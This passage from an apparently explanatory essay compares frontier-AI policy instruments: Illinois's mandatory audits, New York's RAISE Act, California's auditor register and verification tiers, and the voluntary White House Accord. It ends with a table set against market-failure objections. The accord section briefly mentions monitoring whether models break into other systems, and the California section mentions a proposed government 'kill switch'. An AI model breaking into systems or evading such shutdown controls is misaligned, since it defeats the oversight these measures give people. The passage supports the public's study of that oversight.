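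The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York had no clear way to check whether a developer was following its framework. Illinois added one by requiring annual audits from January 2028. Each developer covered must hire an independent auditor to examine its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so it exempts the start-ups that Thierer worries about.

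Illinois also tried to prevent lenient audits, although the developer still chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

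The auditor also checks the developer largely against the developer's own standards. If a company's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards when a rival weakens theirs, as OpenAI's does, the company might do so and still pass the audit. The audit is more useful for catching a company that makes strong promises and quietly breaks them. It would also make strong promises more believable to rivals.

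New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, included a similar audit requirement when the legislature first passed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Much of the industry also lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Andreessen's story about bootleggers leaves out this form of capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken a rule.

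None of this gives victims a new way to recover their losses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them and leave enforcement to each state's attorney general. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, but they face the difficulties that Weil describes.

California has regulated the auditors instead of requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws:

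- AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that assess an AI system's compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, and they may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months.
- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, for which the state will approve "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Once approved, they will have to report each year on their methods and on any funding that might affect their independence.

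A developer in California doesn't have to hire either kind of auditor. Its main legal reason to do so is that, if someone later sues over harm from its model, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but suggests that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer's case, because the report has to list remedies for any deficiencies found, and a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had not applied them. A company that expects a bad report therefore has some reason not to commission an audit.

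The software trade group BSA opposed the bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Newsom has since moved some deadlines forward by about a year, so the state should publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and begin registering auditors that year. He also asked experts to consider stationing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Either measure would go well beyond adjusting market incentives.

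### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and has four parts:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
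- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single way of testing models, so each company can choose its own. Gan adds that the accord does not require companies to publish the results. Customers would then learn that an audit had taken place but not necessarily what the auditor found. The accord also leaves the speed of development to each company, so in Gan's calculation it does not slow the race.

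At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they meet these deadlines, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But Illinois law requires the auditor's independence and the published summary, whereas a company can drop them under the accord whenever it wants.

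Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The race models imply that companies should hold back, but American antitrust law exists to protect customers from rivals who agree to do so. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A law could remove the need for an agreement by requiring the standards directly. Congress was considering one in October, the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

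### How the instruments compare

The table sets each instrument against four objections to relying on markets: developers ignore harm to third parties, competition makes them rush, customers cannot detect hidden faults, and some failures cannot be undone.

| Instrument | Harm to outsiders | Rivalry | Hidden faults | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence liability | Met only if victims can prove carelessness | Mostly stands | Stands if no known precaution would have helped | Stands |
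| Strict liability | Met up to what the developer can pay | Partly met, since speed becomes more expensive | Partly met, since developers pay for unforeseen faults too | Stands |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Met if near misses are common | Partly met, as above | Partly met, if the fault shows itself in a smaller accident | Partly met, if a near miss comes first |
| Compulsory insurance | Met up to the policy limit | Partly met, since no developer can skip it | Met only as far as insurers can test | Partly met, since an insurer can refuse cover before release |
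| Licensed private regulators | Met if the government's targets cover outsiders | Partly met, if all developers must comply | Met only as far as tests can detect them | Partly met, if regulators can block a release |
| Illinois audits | Partly met, through the developer's own framework | Mostly stands, with no limit on speed | Broken promises come to light, but undetectable faults do not | Mostly stands |
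| California's optional audits | Mostly stands | Stands | Partly met, if developers choose an audit | Stands |
| White House Accord | Partly met, if companies comply | Stands | Partly met, but results can stay private | Mostly stands |

Several of these instruments would work better together. Strict liability would give developers a reason to buy insurance, insurers would have a reason to hire rigorous auditors, and the auditors' findings would supply some of the data that insurers lack. The Illinois, New York and California laws deal mainly with disclosure and auditing, and none adopts the strict liability or compulsory insurance in Weil's proposal. They can therefore reveal more about the risks a developer takes without making the developer pay for those risks.
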